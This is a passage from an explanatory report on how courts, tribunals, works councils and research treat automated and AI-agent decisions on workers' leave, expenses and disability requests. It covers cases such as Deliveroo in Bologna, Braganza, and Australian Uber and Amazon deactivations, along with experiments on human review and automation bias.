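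The rest of Canada may follow in part. Bill C-36, a federal privacy bill from June 2026, includes duties for some uses of automated decision systems, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026). Blakes' *Data Governor* (2026) describes them as transparency duties. The federal privacy law that the bill would update covers employees only in federally regulated businesses, such as banks and airlines. If the bill keeps a similar scope, it would leave out most private-sector workers.

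The duties to give reasons and a chance to reply are the easiest to extend to private employers, because an agent can easily provide much of both. The ban on rigid rules is harder to extend, because a company may legitimately want a strict €150 limit with no exceptions, and nothing in its constitution obliges it to be flexible. The rule about who decides hardly transfers, since a private employer can normally choose its own decision-makers. That rule does matter where the company's own policy names a decision-maker, as the sales engineer's travel policy does for higher hotel rates.

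## How do labour courts, arbitrators and works councils treat such decisions?

Judges in labour cases seldom need to know whether a person or a program refused a request, because the refusal is the employer's either way. They decide whether the employer broke the contract, discriminated or acted unreasonably. Australia's Fair Work Act, for example, forbids employers to refuse paid annual leave unreasonably. The call-centre worker could rely on that rule even if a manager had confirmed the refusal, and though she wanted only two days off. Her employer would struggle to defend a refusal based on an out-of-date calendar, at least once she had pointed out the mistake.

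After a year's service, the payroll clerk would have a more detailed right under the same Act to ask for different hours because of her disability. The employer must discuss the request with her and answer in writing within 21 days. It may refuse only on reasonable business grounds, and "No report found" is not obviously one of them.

The drawback of such rules is that nobody knows exactly what "reasonable" means until a court or tribunal has looked at the facts, usually long after the dates in question.

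### Deliveroo's booking system in Bologna

The leading case on routine scheduling by software is a ruling by the labour court in Bologna, Italy, on 31 December 2020. Three unions had complained about how the delivery company Deliveroo let its riders book work. *L’ordinanza del Tribunale di Bologna in merito alla possibile discriminatorietà dell’algoritmo utilizzato* (Fava, 2021) describes a system in which riders chose their sessions for the week at 11:00, 15:00 or 17:00, depending on a ranking that combined indices of their reliability and of how often they worked at peak times. Riders with high scores chose first, and those with the lowest had little chance of booking anything, according to IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna*.

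According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italy*, Deliveroo's software began to lower the reliability scores of riders who failed to cancel a session at least 24 hours in advance, whatever the reason. A rider who woke up with a fever or joined a strike on the day lost points, while one who cancelled two days ahead to go to the beach did not. Strikers could protect their scores by cancelling a day early, but that would give Deliveroo time to fill their slots.

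The court found indirect discrimination, which means that a rule applies equally to everyone but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. Deliveroo in effect argued that the software treated all absences alike. The court saw this equal treatment as the problem, because a rider exercising a legal right to strike isn't in the same position as one who just doesn't turn up. It also noted that Deliveroo already made exceptions for some accidents and for faults in the app, so the company could take reasons into account when it wanted to.

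The unions' legal claim was discrimination against union activity, a narrower ground than accounts of the case suggest when they emphasize illness. Purificato discusses at length in *Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo's Algorithm* whether anti-discrimination law covers union activity, and concludes that it does. She also describes the system as "potentially" discriminatory. Deliveroo objected that the trial had not produced a single rider who had actually suffered. That is a fair objection to a claim for lost earnings but a weaker one to a finding about the rule itself, since riders who couldn't see the other rankings had no way to prove which session they had lost by striking.

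The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and publicise the decision. IOE's *Italy*, a summary from the international employers' organisation, also mentions an order to modify the algorithm, but Deliveroo had stopped using the booking system on 2 November, so there was probably little left to modify. No rider got compensation for a lost session, because no rider was a party to the case.

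Under the ruling, an employer's leave agent may still ignore reasons that the law doesn't protect, so it may treat the call-centre worker's request for time off to help a sister move house like any other. But if the agent gives staff with good attendance priority for popular dates, and counts against the clerk the mornings when her arthritis made her late, she could rely on the Bologna court's reasoning in a claim under disability law. Her employer would be in a worse position than Deliveroo, because an agent that reads messages has probably already received her reason for being late.

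### What Italian unions can demand to see

Unions can challenge a rule like Deliveroo's only if they know about it. Since August 2022, Italian employers have had to tell workers and their unions about the automated systems they use to manage staff, including how the systems work and which data they use. In 2023, courts in Palermo and Turin applied this duty to Foodinho, the company that runs the Glovo delivery app in Italy. They held that withholding the information from unions was anti-union conduct, which Italian judges can use a fast procedure to order an employer to stop.

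The government narrowed the duty in May 2023 to fully automated systems and added protection for trade secrets. The Turin court still ruled against Foodinho that August because it considered the app's systems fully automated.

The duty also binds ordinary employers. The call-centre worker's union could use it to learn that the agent relies on the team calendar without checking with anyone that it is right. But an employer whose manager confirms every refusal can now reply that its system isn't fully automated, and the union would again have to argue about whether the manager's confirmation was a meaningful review.

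### When the contract leaves the choice to the employer

In the United Kingdom, a worker with no statute to rely on can sometimes challenge how the employer used a discretion the contract gave it. The main authority is Braganza v BP Shipping, a 2015 Supreme Court case about an engineer who disappeared at sea. His contract excluded the death benefit if, in the company's opinion, his own wilful act had caused his death. An internal team investigated the disappearance, mainly to improve safety, and thought suicide was the most likely explanation. A manager adopted that view and refused the benefit.

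The court reviewed both the process and the result, because an employer must consider only what is relevant and must not reach a result that no reasonable employer could reach. BP failed because suicide is inherently unlikely and a finding of it needs strong evidence, yet the manager had not asked whether the report contained any. The manager had simply adopted a conclusion that other people had reached for another purpose. A manager who confirms an agent's recommendation without examining the evidence for it makes a similar mistake.

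The test is still lenient. Judges don't ask what they would have decided, and two of the five in BP's case thought the company was entitled to reach its conclusion.

The sales engineer may not need Braganza. If his travel policy is part of the contract and lets a line manager approve a higher rate, the manager has already used that discretion and the company owes the engineer €190. If the policy only says that the company "may" repay higher rates, the manager's approval is plainly a relevant matter, and an agent that applied the €150 limit without looking for it failed to consider it. The company will answer that the engineer never attached the chat message, which is a reasonable answer to his first claim but not to a second one with the message attached.

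The leave request is harder to challenge. British working time rules let an employer refuse particular dates without giving a reason, provided it gives notice at least as long as the leave itself, so two days' notice is enough for two days off. The call-centre worker therefore has to find a clause in her contract that gives managers discretion, such as one saying they will "consider" requests. She could then argue that the number of people at work was relevant and that her employer got the number wrong. Her argument would be much stronger if she had pointed out the error before Thursday, because an employer that ignores a correction is much easier to criticise than one that relied on its own records.

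Employees also have a more modest right to have their grievances heard. An appeal tribunal held in 1995 that employers must give staff a reasonable and prompt opportunity to have grievances dealt with, in a case about two jewellery salesmen who could get nobody to deal with their complaint about falling pay. A company that uses software to refuse leave and gives workers nobody to complain to could breach that duty. The salesmen's remedy was to resign and claim unfair dismissal, which would not help a worker who only wanted a day off.

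### Template replies before the Australian tribunal

Australia's Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal, has looked more closely than most courts at what happens between an automated notice and a final decision. It hears platform workers' claims of unfair deactivation under rules that took effect on 26 August 2024. Workers need six months of regular work to qualify, so the decisions date from 2025 onwards.

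Under a government code, the platform must normally warn the worker first, with enough detail for a reasonable person to understand the problem. It must then send a preliminary notice with reasons and give the worker time to reply. The worker can ask to talk to a representative. A "human representative" must consider the response and make any further inquiries it reasonably calls for before the platform can send a final notice. If the platform has reasonable grounds for an immediate suspension, it can skip the warning but not the later steps. If the worker disputes the outcome, the platform has to prove that it followed the code.

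In *Sajid Saleem Warraich v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd Trading AS Uber* (2025), Uber couldn't prove to the Fair Work Commission that a driver had behaved as passengers alleged. Mr Warraich had completed about 7,000 trips when Uber closed his account over complaints of racist and sexist behaviour. He first saw the complaints during the case, having previously received only general messages, one of which addressed him as Ali. He had a dashcam, but he couldn't look for the footage without the dates and times of the trips, and by the hearing it was gone.

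Uber argued that it withholds such details as standard practice to protect passengers from retaliation. This is a serious concern in some cases, and the code allows for it. The commissioner objected that Uber withheld details routinely, with no evidence that this driver was a danger to anyone. Uber's witness had read the internal ticket but taken no part in the decision, and she did not appear to have spoken to those who had. The commissioner found "minimal probative evidence that humans were involved in the process at all" and ordered Uber to restore the account.

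Automatic replies mattered more in *Gopal Bandameeda v Amazon Commercial Services Pty Ltd* (2025). Mr Bandameeda, who had made around 22,000 deliveries for Amazon, took a few steps into a customer's house to leave an envelope on a table. Amazon suspended him at 11:46 on 7 April 2025 and gave him 48 hours to respond. He replied within two hours, apologised, and gave phone numbers for his wife and a friend because he finds written English difficult. Amazon called neither of them. It sent the final notice at 8:56 the next morning, about 21 hours after the suspension, and did not mention his reply. He wrote back that he wanted to talk to the team but was "getting auto reply for this issue".

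Amazon argued that Mr Bandameeda had never requested a discussion. The commissioner called this disingenuous and was not satisfied that any person had considered his response. The commissioner also held the speed of the final notice and the lack of follow-up questions against Amazon. Only Mr Bandameeda could supply the crucial fact, which was that a man inside the house had told him to drop the package there. A phone call would have revealed this, just as a question to the call-centre worker would have revealed her colleague's cancelled leave. He got his account and lost earnings back.

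In April 2026 a three-member bench ruled on a process in which human reviewers had limited discretion. HCAMag's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* reports that Umair Ayyub lost his account because his satisfaction rating fell below 85%, although customers and merchants had rated only 7.2% of his deliveries. Software handled everything up to the preliminary notice. A review team in the Philippines or India then read his response but could consider only five prescribed matters, which did not include Canberra's parking and traffic. The bench held that the code requires a human to weigh the relevant considerations. *Uber driver Michael was assaulted by passengers* (Ittimani, 2026) reports that the bench called the approach "illogical and arbitrary".

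An employer can easily build the same fault into an HR system. If the reviewer's screen lists five permitted reasons for overturning a refusal, and "the calendar is wrong" isn't one of them, the reviewer can't help the call-centre worker however carefully they read her message.

Platforms win some of these cases. FairWorkMate's *Application by the Applicant* summarises one in which Uber followed the code after three complaints about a driver, with a week between the preliminary notice and the deactivation. Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court dismisses Uber driver's challenge to deactivation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the court dismissed another driver's challenge, finding that his AI-assisted arguments disclosed no jurisdictional error. Two earlier drivers lost cases involving the same 85% threshold as Mr Ayyub's. They represented themselves, while he had a union and a barrister,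 so advocacy may explain the different outcomes as much as the facts do.

Uber also objects to the rules themselves, claiming that they jeopardise passenger safety. It raised concerns with Victoria's transport safety regulator after one decision, according to So (2026), in *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety*. The objection is somewhat persuasive where a platform has to restore an account because of a defective notice, although a deactivation for proven serious misconduct is never unfair under the Act. It is hardly persuasive for decisions about leave or expenses, where a review endangers nobody.

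The rules don't cover ordinary employees, and they can exclude people whose managers assign their work. Business Chamber Queensland's *The human touch* describes a transcription worker whose claim failed because she could not show that she did "digital platform work". She might have qualified if the business had used software to allocate the work without meaningful human involvement.

### German works councils and the limits of their agreements

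All these cases began after someone had lost something, but German works councils can intervene before an employer starts using an agent. Employees elect these councils to represent them in a workplace, separately from any union. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long read "designed to" as "capable of", so the employer's intentions don't matter. An agent that logs every request, and how fast each manager confirms a refusal, is almost certainly capable of such monitoring. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides.

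The council can use this power to bargain for protections an individual worker lacks, such as a named reviewer, a deadline or a rule against refusing a request before asking the worker about it. It must also agree to the general rules on holidays, and to an individual employee's dates if she and the employer can't settle them. The call-centre worker in Germany could therefore take the dispute over her two days of leave to the works council without having to meet any GDPR threshold, though a conciliation board is unlikely to sit before Thursday. In the case of the hotel bill, the council can influence the software but not the €150 limit.

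Many German workplaces have no works council because the staff have never elected one. Where a council exists, not all software triggers its rights. In 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees using ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they did there. That reasoning would hardly apply to an HR agent that runs on the company's own system.

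An agreement with the works council does not necessarily settle an employer's data protection problems, as the Court of Justice made clear on 19 December 2024 in K GmbH (C-65/23). A German company was testing Workday's HR software and sent employee data to its parent's server in the United States. A works agreement permitted the transfer of certain data, but the company also sent salaries, home addresses and tax numbers. An employee who chaired the works council sued for €3,000.

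The Court held that a works agreement on employee data must meet the GDPR's general requirements, including that the processing be necessary. National judges must be able to review fully whether it does, even though the employer and the works council know the workplace better than judges do. In May 2025, the Federal Labour Court awarded the employee €200 for losing control over his data.

The judgment concerned the GDPR's basic principles and legal grounds, not Article 22. But if a works council can't authorise an unnecessary data transfer, it probably can't waive the clerk's protection against an automated decision about her health either. An employer should treat the works agreement as an addition to the GDPR.

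### What Amazon may measure

A French case about Amazon's warehouses shows that the GDPR's minimum can be lower than workers expect. Employees there carry scanners that record each task. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* explains that one indicator flagged items scanned suspiciously fast, and another, "idle time", appeared when a scanner sent no data for more than ten minutes. The French regulator, the CNIL, considered this monitoring excessive and fined Amazon €32 million in December 2023. Amazon defended the indicators as a way to support employees and keep orders moving safely.

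On 23 December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, largely accepted the indicators. According to ACA-Europe's *Overview of the months of December 2025 and January*, the court held that they did not go beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required, or unduly infringe workers' privacy or their right to healthy and safe conditions. But it found that Amazon broke the data minimisation rule by keeping all the figures for 31 days for various purposes, and it reduced the fine to €15 million.

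The case was about measuring workers, so it doesn't settle whether Amazon could let software refuse someone leave because of high idle time. But employers can infer from it that close, continuous measurement of routine work may be lawful if they delete the data soon enough. The fairness of a ten-minute limit for someone with arthritis is a matter for disability and labour law, or for whoever negotiates with the employer.

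### Grievances, arbitration and clauses on AI

In the United States, the contract a union negotiates with an employer usually provides a grievance procedure. The worker or the union complains first to a supervisor and then to more senior managers. If they reject the complaint, the union can take the case to an arbitrator, a private judge whom both sides choose. Courts rarely overturn the arbitrator's decision.

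Most union contracts allow discipline only for "just cause". Arbitrators commonly ask whether the employee knew the rule, whether the employer investigated fairly before imposing discipline, and whether the punishment fits. If attendance software issues a clerk a written warning for repeatedly arriving at ten, her employer has to justify the warning, and saying that the system issued it would be a weak justification. If she had asked for later hours and nobody had looked into her request, an arbitrator would want to know why.

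Just cause doesn't cover refusing a day off or a hotel bill, since neither is discipline. The union has to show instead that the employer broke the contract's terms on leave or expenses. Where those terms leave managers a choice, arbitrators tend to ask whether they used it arbitrarily, much as a British judge would under Braganza. The union has a considerable advantage over a lone worker because federal labour law entitles it to information relevant to a grievance, which could include the agent's log and the version of the policy the agent applied.

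The procedure is slow, and workers usually have to obey first and complain afterwards. An arbitrator might later award the call-centre worker other days off, but if she stays at home on Thursday without approval, she may face discipline even if her grievance is good. The union also decides which cases go to arbitration, and only about 6% of private-sector workers in the country belong to a union.

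Some unions have started to bargain about AI. In 2025, game testers at ZeniMax, a Microsoft company, ratified a contract with protections on AI. So far many such clauses concern jobs and the content of the work more than decisions about individuals, but arbitrators do enforce them. In late 2025 one ruled that the news company Politico had broken its union contract by introducing AI products, which wrote summaries and reports for readers, without the promised notice and human oversight. A clause promising human oversight of leave decisions could be enforceable in the same way.

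Spain's 2021 national agreement for bank employees gives them a right not to be subject to decisions based only on automated variables, except where the law allows such decisions. An employee who disagrees with a decision based solely on an algorithm can ask the people designated by the bank to intervene. The clause sets no minimum level of seriousness, so a bank's call-centre worker could try to use it to challenge a decision about two days' leave, but she would have to show that the software alone made the decision.

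## Do human review and appeals correct wrong decisions?

Most of the rules described so far assume that a person reviewing a refusal will notice a mistake, and that workers will object if nobody does. Researchers have tested these assumptions mainly in recruitment and platform work.

### What managers report

The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) presents the first representative survey of algorithmic management across several countries. It covered more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States. In the United States, 90% said their firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan.

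These figures cover much more than AI agents. The OECD asked about 15 uses of software, with or without AI, and counted any firm that reported at least one, including a company that only tracks working hours electronically. The list covers allocating schedules but not approving leave, expenses or disability adjustments, so the survey can't show how many employers let software refuse such requests.

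Six in ten managers said the tools improved their decisions, though this is a self-assessment. Their main reasons were that they had more information, could decide faster and had more autonomy. Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the tools reported at least one problem. The most common, at 28%, was unclear accountability when a decision is wrong, and 27% said they couldn't follow the software's logic. Employers would often choose these managers as reviewers. A manager who doesn't understand why the software rejected the sales engineer's €190 hotel bill can still overturn the rejection, but would have to work through the claim from the beginning.

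The OECD's summary of the survey, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, reports that nearly 90% of managers said their firms had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits, consultation with workers or a complaint channel. Guidelines were the most common. A firm can truthfully report having a complaint channel even if no complaint has ever changed a decision. The OECD says researchers still need to measure how well these safeguards work.

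### How often reviewers follow bad advice

Psychologists studied automation bias in pilots and other operators long before anyone used AI in HR. They found that people overlooked problems the system hadn't flagged and acted on its incorrect advice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI. In 2022, the American scholar Ben Green applied such findings to 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. Green also warned that such policies can make faulty software seem acceptable.

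More recent experiments have tested this with AI hiring recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for interviews. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three people. Names and club memberships indicated whether a candidate was white, Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers matched the candidates' work histories for quality. In some rounds, participants also saw recommendations from a simulated AI system that favoured one group.

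Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the AI favoured a group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time, whether the recommendations matched or contradicted common American stereotypes about who does which job. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference, so employers can't assume that experienced HR staff would be unaffected.

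Some participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise meant to reveal unconscious associations, in this case between race and status. This helped a little, raising the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job by 13%. Participants' opinion of the AI also affected their choices, but in some conditions its recommendations could still influence even those who considered them poor or unimportant.

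Because the candidates were about equally good, choosing a recommended one was never an obvious mistake. The bias appeared only across many choices, each of which a participant could have defended. The payroll clerk could face the same difficulty if an agent demanded medical reports more often from people with arthritis than from people with other conditions. A reviewer who looked only at the clerk's request would see a missing report and a rule that requires one. The experiment is weaker evidence about plain mistakes, such as a leave request that the agent recorded for the wrong Friday.

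*Bias in the Loop* (2025) offers more useful evidence on plain mistakes. In this randomised experiment, 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. The researchers varied the quality of the first three suggestions, the financial rewards for good performance, and whether participants had to correct the errors they flagged. Participants who had to make corrections became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while those who liked automation relied on it too much.

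In this experiment, people who noticed an error had extra work to do. Payroll software also creates extra work when it makes managers type a reason before overriding a refusal, and a manager at the end of a long queue may decide that a slightly odd entry isn't worth the trouble. But labelling data is much less personal than deciding about a colleague's leave, and a manager who knows the colleague may make more effort.

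### Overruling the software for the wrong reasons

Reviewers can also ignore good advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, first had members of the public add up numbers for five minutes. The HR professionals then chose one person from each of several pairs, as if hiring them, and earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums. The bankers made similar choices about whom to lend to.

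A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had help from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had help from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those with AI help which system they had, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference, because the professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. They didn't follow either closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

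Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women, while those with the generic system favoured men. The fair system removed the gender difference but not the preference for one nationality. EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission team that summarised the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

An employer therefore can't judge its reviewers by how often they disagree with the software, because these professionals disagreed often and partly to suit their own preferences. Earlier research by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found a similar pattern among public officials, who trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their own professional judgement. If a team leader already thinks the call-centre worker takes too many Fridays off, a recommended refusal will look sensible, and the team leader may not check the calendar behind it.

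Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer, and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. A manager who reviews leave requests has the same problem, because if a worker accepts a wrong refusal without complaint, the manager has no sign that it was wrong.

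People followed the AI much more closely in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues than in the one by Gaudeul and colleagues, but the experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Gaudeul and colleagues' participants were European professionals whose pay depended on the result, and the applicants they considered differed in education, income and interview scores as well as gender and nationality. Having more information about the applicants may have made them more confident about deciding for themselves.

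### Where people did better

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiters who searched a database of CVs themselves, software that matched candidates to jobs, and a combination of the two on a real recruitment platform. The recruiters' own lists were fairer by gender than those from the AI alone, and more deliberation by recruiters led to fairer results.

The study presents this as evidence for human oversight, but recruiters who search a database aren't checking a finished answer. The result better supports letting people reach their own view before they see the software's. The study also measured the gender balance of lists, and a balanced list can still leave out the best applicant.

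Other studies suggest that laboratory experiments exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't find it tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine that found it used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. These workers had no stake in the subject and earn more by working faster. When experts doing realistic tasks did show the bias, the evidence for it was much weaker.

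This is encouraging for a team leader who reviews the leave of eleven people they know, but less so for a manager who must confirm fifty refusals in ten minutes. Even if that manager is an expert, their incentives resemble a crowd worker's. Thirteen studies are also too few to separate the effect of expertise from that of other differences, such as how hard the task was.

None of this research measures how often reviewers find missing facts, such as those absent from the three workers' files. In the experiments on job applicants, participants had the relevant details on the screen and only had to weigh them.

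### Warehouse workers who dispute a record

In Amazon's American warehouses, workers often have to supply the missing fact themselves. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reports on two years of research in three online communities of Amazon warehouse workers, including interviews with 16 workers from 12 states. As in Amazon's French warehouses, scanners track idle time. After a few minutes without a scan, the system logs "time off task", which can lead to a warning. One interviewee said that more than two hours of it meant instant dismissal.

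Nearly all the interviewees said these records are often wrong. Scanners log people out without warning, and workers' figures fall when a conveyor belt stops. Some jobs, such as restocking stations, involve no scanning, so the system records the worker as idle unless somebody enters a code by hand.

A worker whose record shows a gap has to explain it to a manager. This is a real form of human review, because the manager can clear the gap and has some knowledge of the building. One interviewee said explaining had "varying levels of success", since some managers accepted the explanation and others gave a verbal warning anyway. Another worker, whose record wrongly showed an hour's break, got out of trouble thanks to a decent relationship with management, but said other people might not be able to.

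The call-centre worker could have the same experience. If her team leader likes her, briefly mentioning the cancelled leave may be enough to get the error corrected. A colleague who gets on badly with the team leader could give the same explanation and be told that the calendar stands. Managers with discretion can correct errors, but they may do so more readily for some workers than for others.

Several interviewees hadn't known at first how the company measured their work. One found out only when he wondered how managers knew how many packages he had handled. Workers who did understand the system sometimes avoided disputes by working around it. One arranged for a friend at the next station to come over and scan an item so that no gap appeared. An employer that sees few disputes in a month might therefore assume that its records are accurate.

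The sixteen interviewees were mostly in their twenties, and all belonged to online communities where people discuss problems at work. Their accounts can show how attempts to correct a decision succeed or fail, but can't establish what share of Amazon's workers get a correction.

### Drivers and couriers who ask the app

Platform workers often have no manager to ask. Kumar and Narayanan (2026), in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, interviewed 16 drivers, couriers and home-service workers in and around Delhi and in Bengaluru, and 21 platform executives, business leaders and worker advocates. Software allocates much of the work and measures performance, but the workers generally believed that people made the decisions. When asked who, they named supervisors, store managers and even "a team in Bangalore".

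A courier who thinks that head office chose to penalise him may accept the penalty as company policy, when he might have reported it if he had thought it was a software error. One worker was penalised for not wearing the company T-shirt, although he had sent a photo of himself in it, as the app required. Anyone who looked at the photo could presumably have seen within seconds that the penalty was wrong.

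The workers used the complaint procedure. Chat support was the feature they used most, and it worked well for urgent problems during a job, such as cancelling an order or reaching a customer, but badly for penalties, missing pay and closed accounts. The platform had no deadline for handling complaints, its answers often didn't solve the problem, and it sometimes gave no reason for its decision. One worker said a previous platform's chatbot could respond only from the data it had. The workers wanted to call a person and get an answer by a fixed date.

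Platform staff used to visit workers and handle complaints in local offices, but companies cut many of these jobs after the pandemic. One interviewee mentioned a food courier who lost ₹3,200, perhaps a large part of a week's income, after a single customer complaint. Another said that platforms had closed the accounts of workers who complained or joined protests. These are individual stories, and the study doesn't include the companies' versions. But even if such a story is untrue, a courier who has heard it has a good reason to keep quiet about a small penalty.

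A group of couriers in Delhi got a faster answer by striking. During the fieldwork, workers for a rapid-delivery company stopped accepting orders because the company had cut their pay while new recruits earned more for the same work. The company raised the payments and the strike ended. But that pay policy affected many people, and colleagues are unlikely to strike over a dispute about one person's T-shirt.

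### Decisions that workers can't see

Some workers lack the figures they need to complain effectively. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, studied Uber's pay in the United Kingdom with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data. They used records of more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers, who had obtained the records through their right of access, and discussed their analysis plans with 15 drivers.

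Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, at first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it began setting the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, and stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid. It now also forbids drivers to ask passengers what they paid. One driver learned from a passenger that she had paid £64, of which he received £32.

The records showed that Uber's average share stayed at 25%, as the company had said. But the median driver now gave up 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. Of the 114 drivers with records from the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards. The researchers can't say how much of that the new pricing caused, since passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed. Drivers who sign up with a campaigning organisation may also have had more problems than most.

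A driver would have found it very hard to discover this alone. Uber's reply to a data request typically contained 40 to 45 files, with no trip number to link a fare to the driver's pay, so the researchers had to match fares and pay by time. Since December 2024, Uber has shown drivers its average share for each week, but drivers still can't tell from a weekly average which trip to question.

Workers can notice refused leave more easily than a low fare, because they know what they asked for and didn't get. But a pattern across many workers would be just as hard to notice. If the agent refused one team's requests twice as often as another's because of a badly kept calendar, each member would know only about their own refusals.

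### What a reversal rate can show

An employer or platform could answer criticism by publishing how many of its decisions it reverses on appeal, but that figure would not show how many of its decisions are wrong. Suppose software refuses 1,000 expense claims, 20 employees appeal and 10 win. The reversal rate is 50%, but nobody has reviewed the other 980 refusals. Half of them could also be wrong, or perhaps only employees with excellent evidence appealed.

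A low success rate for appeals is also hard to interpret. If only one appeal in 20 succeeds, the software may be accurate, or the reviewers may be confirming whatever it decided. The Australian tribunal cases show that a company can answer an appeal without anyone considering the worker's reply, and that appeal would still count as unsuccessful. Telling these explanations apart requires checking a sample of refusals, including uncontested ones, against the facts.

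### Feeling fairly treated and getting the right answer

Researchers often ask people how fair a procedure seems, which is much easier to measure than whether its decisions are correct. In a 2023 experiment, *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people about the fairness of an automated decision on a loan application, varying whether the applicant got an explanation, whether a person oversaw the decision, and whether the applicant could contest it. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had either effect.

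This may be because applicants can use an appeal themselves, while a background reviewer is just part of the company. Oversight may still affect how people feel in some cases, and the result doesn't show whether oversight corrects errors. Participants also judged a made-up case, so none of them had to confront a boss.

People's sense of fairness also depends on whether the decision favours them. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that compared five ways of explaining an automated decision. The explanations generally improved people's understanding, but their fairness ratings depended more on whether the outcome was favourable than on the style of explanation. The review also describes an experiment on shortlisting job candidates, in which people rated a system as fairer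 when the researchers had made it fairer. Perceptions of fairness can therefore reflect real differences between systems, at least when people can see those differences.

In a 2018 experiment that came closer to routine decisions, Min Kyung Lee asked people to judge management decisions made by either an algorithm or a person. They thought the algorithm was less fair than a person at hiring and evaluating staff, but about equally fair at assigning and scheduling work. The call-centre worker may therefore not mind software handling her leave, as long as it decides correctly.

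Feeling fairly treated has some value of its own and may make workers more willing to appeal. But an appeal can feel fair without correcting a wrong decision. The team leader might phone the call-centre worker, listen kindly to the story about her sister and confirm the refusal without checking the calendar. She may feel respected but still miss the house move. The sales engineer, by contrast, might resubmit his claim with the missing message, get his €190 from the same software within seconds and remain annoyed about the first refusal. If the employer measured its procedure by a satisfaction survey, the phone call could easily score higher than the resubmission.

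### How far the findings apply to leave and expenses

Few studies directly examine appeals against refused leave or expense claims, so most of the evidence comes from recruitment and platforms. Some of it probably makes reviewers look worse than they would be with routine requests. Sensible recruiters can disagree about the best candidate, but the date on a leave request is a matter of fact. Errors such as a misread date should be easier to catch, provided that the reviewer opens the original message.

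Other differences work against the employee. A recruiter who rejects the candidate the AI recommended can interview someone else. But a team leader who overturns a leave refusal may have to find cover for two days, and a manager who approves the hotel bill may have to pay it from the department's budget. These reviewers have their own reason to agree with a refusal, and the recruitment experiments didn't test how that affects their decisions.

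The findings on bias apply most directly to the payroll clerk's case, because her reviewer has to make a judgement about a person as well as check a rule. If the agent's recommendations are systematically harsher towards people with some disabilities, the recruitment experiments give little reason to expect a reviewer who sees one case at a time to notice.

The warehouse study is the best guide to how the call-centre worker's complaint might go, because Amazon's warehouse workers, like her, see their managers every day. She can speak to a manager who knows the team, which the couriers in Delhi and Bengaluru often couldn't do. But that manager probably also decides her shifts, and the warehouse workers' accounts suggest that whether a correction succeeds can depend on how well the worker and manager get on.

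## How can an employer build a review procedure for an agent?

If an employer settles in advance who reviews a refusal, when, and with what information, a correction will depend less on how well the worker gets on with the manager. The employer first has to decide what the agent may do alone. *Agentic AI in the Workplace* (2026), a report for employers by the law firm Littler, recommends treating autonomy as "a deliberate design decision", so an employer shouldn't simply keep the supplier's default settings.

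### What the agent may grant alone

An agent can safely grant a request when the rule is clear, the records are reliable and a mistaken approval would do little harm. For example, it could approve a €40 taxi fare with a receipt, or two days' leave in a well-staffed week. Requests that mention illness, bereavement or a legal right should go to a person, because the agent may not recognise what the law requires.

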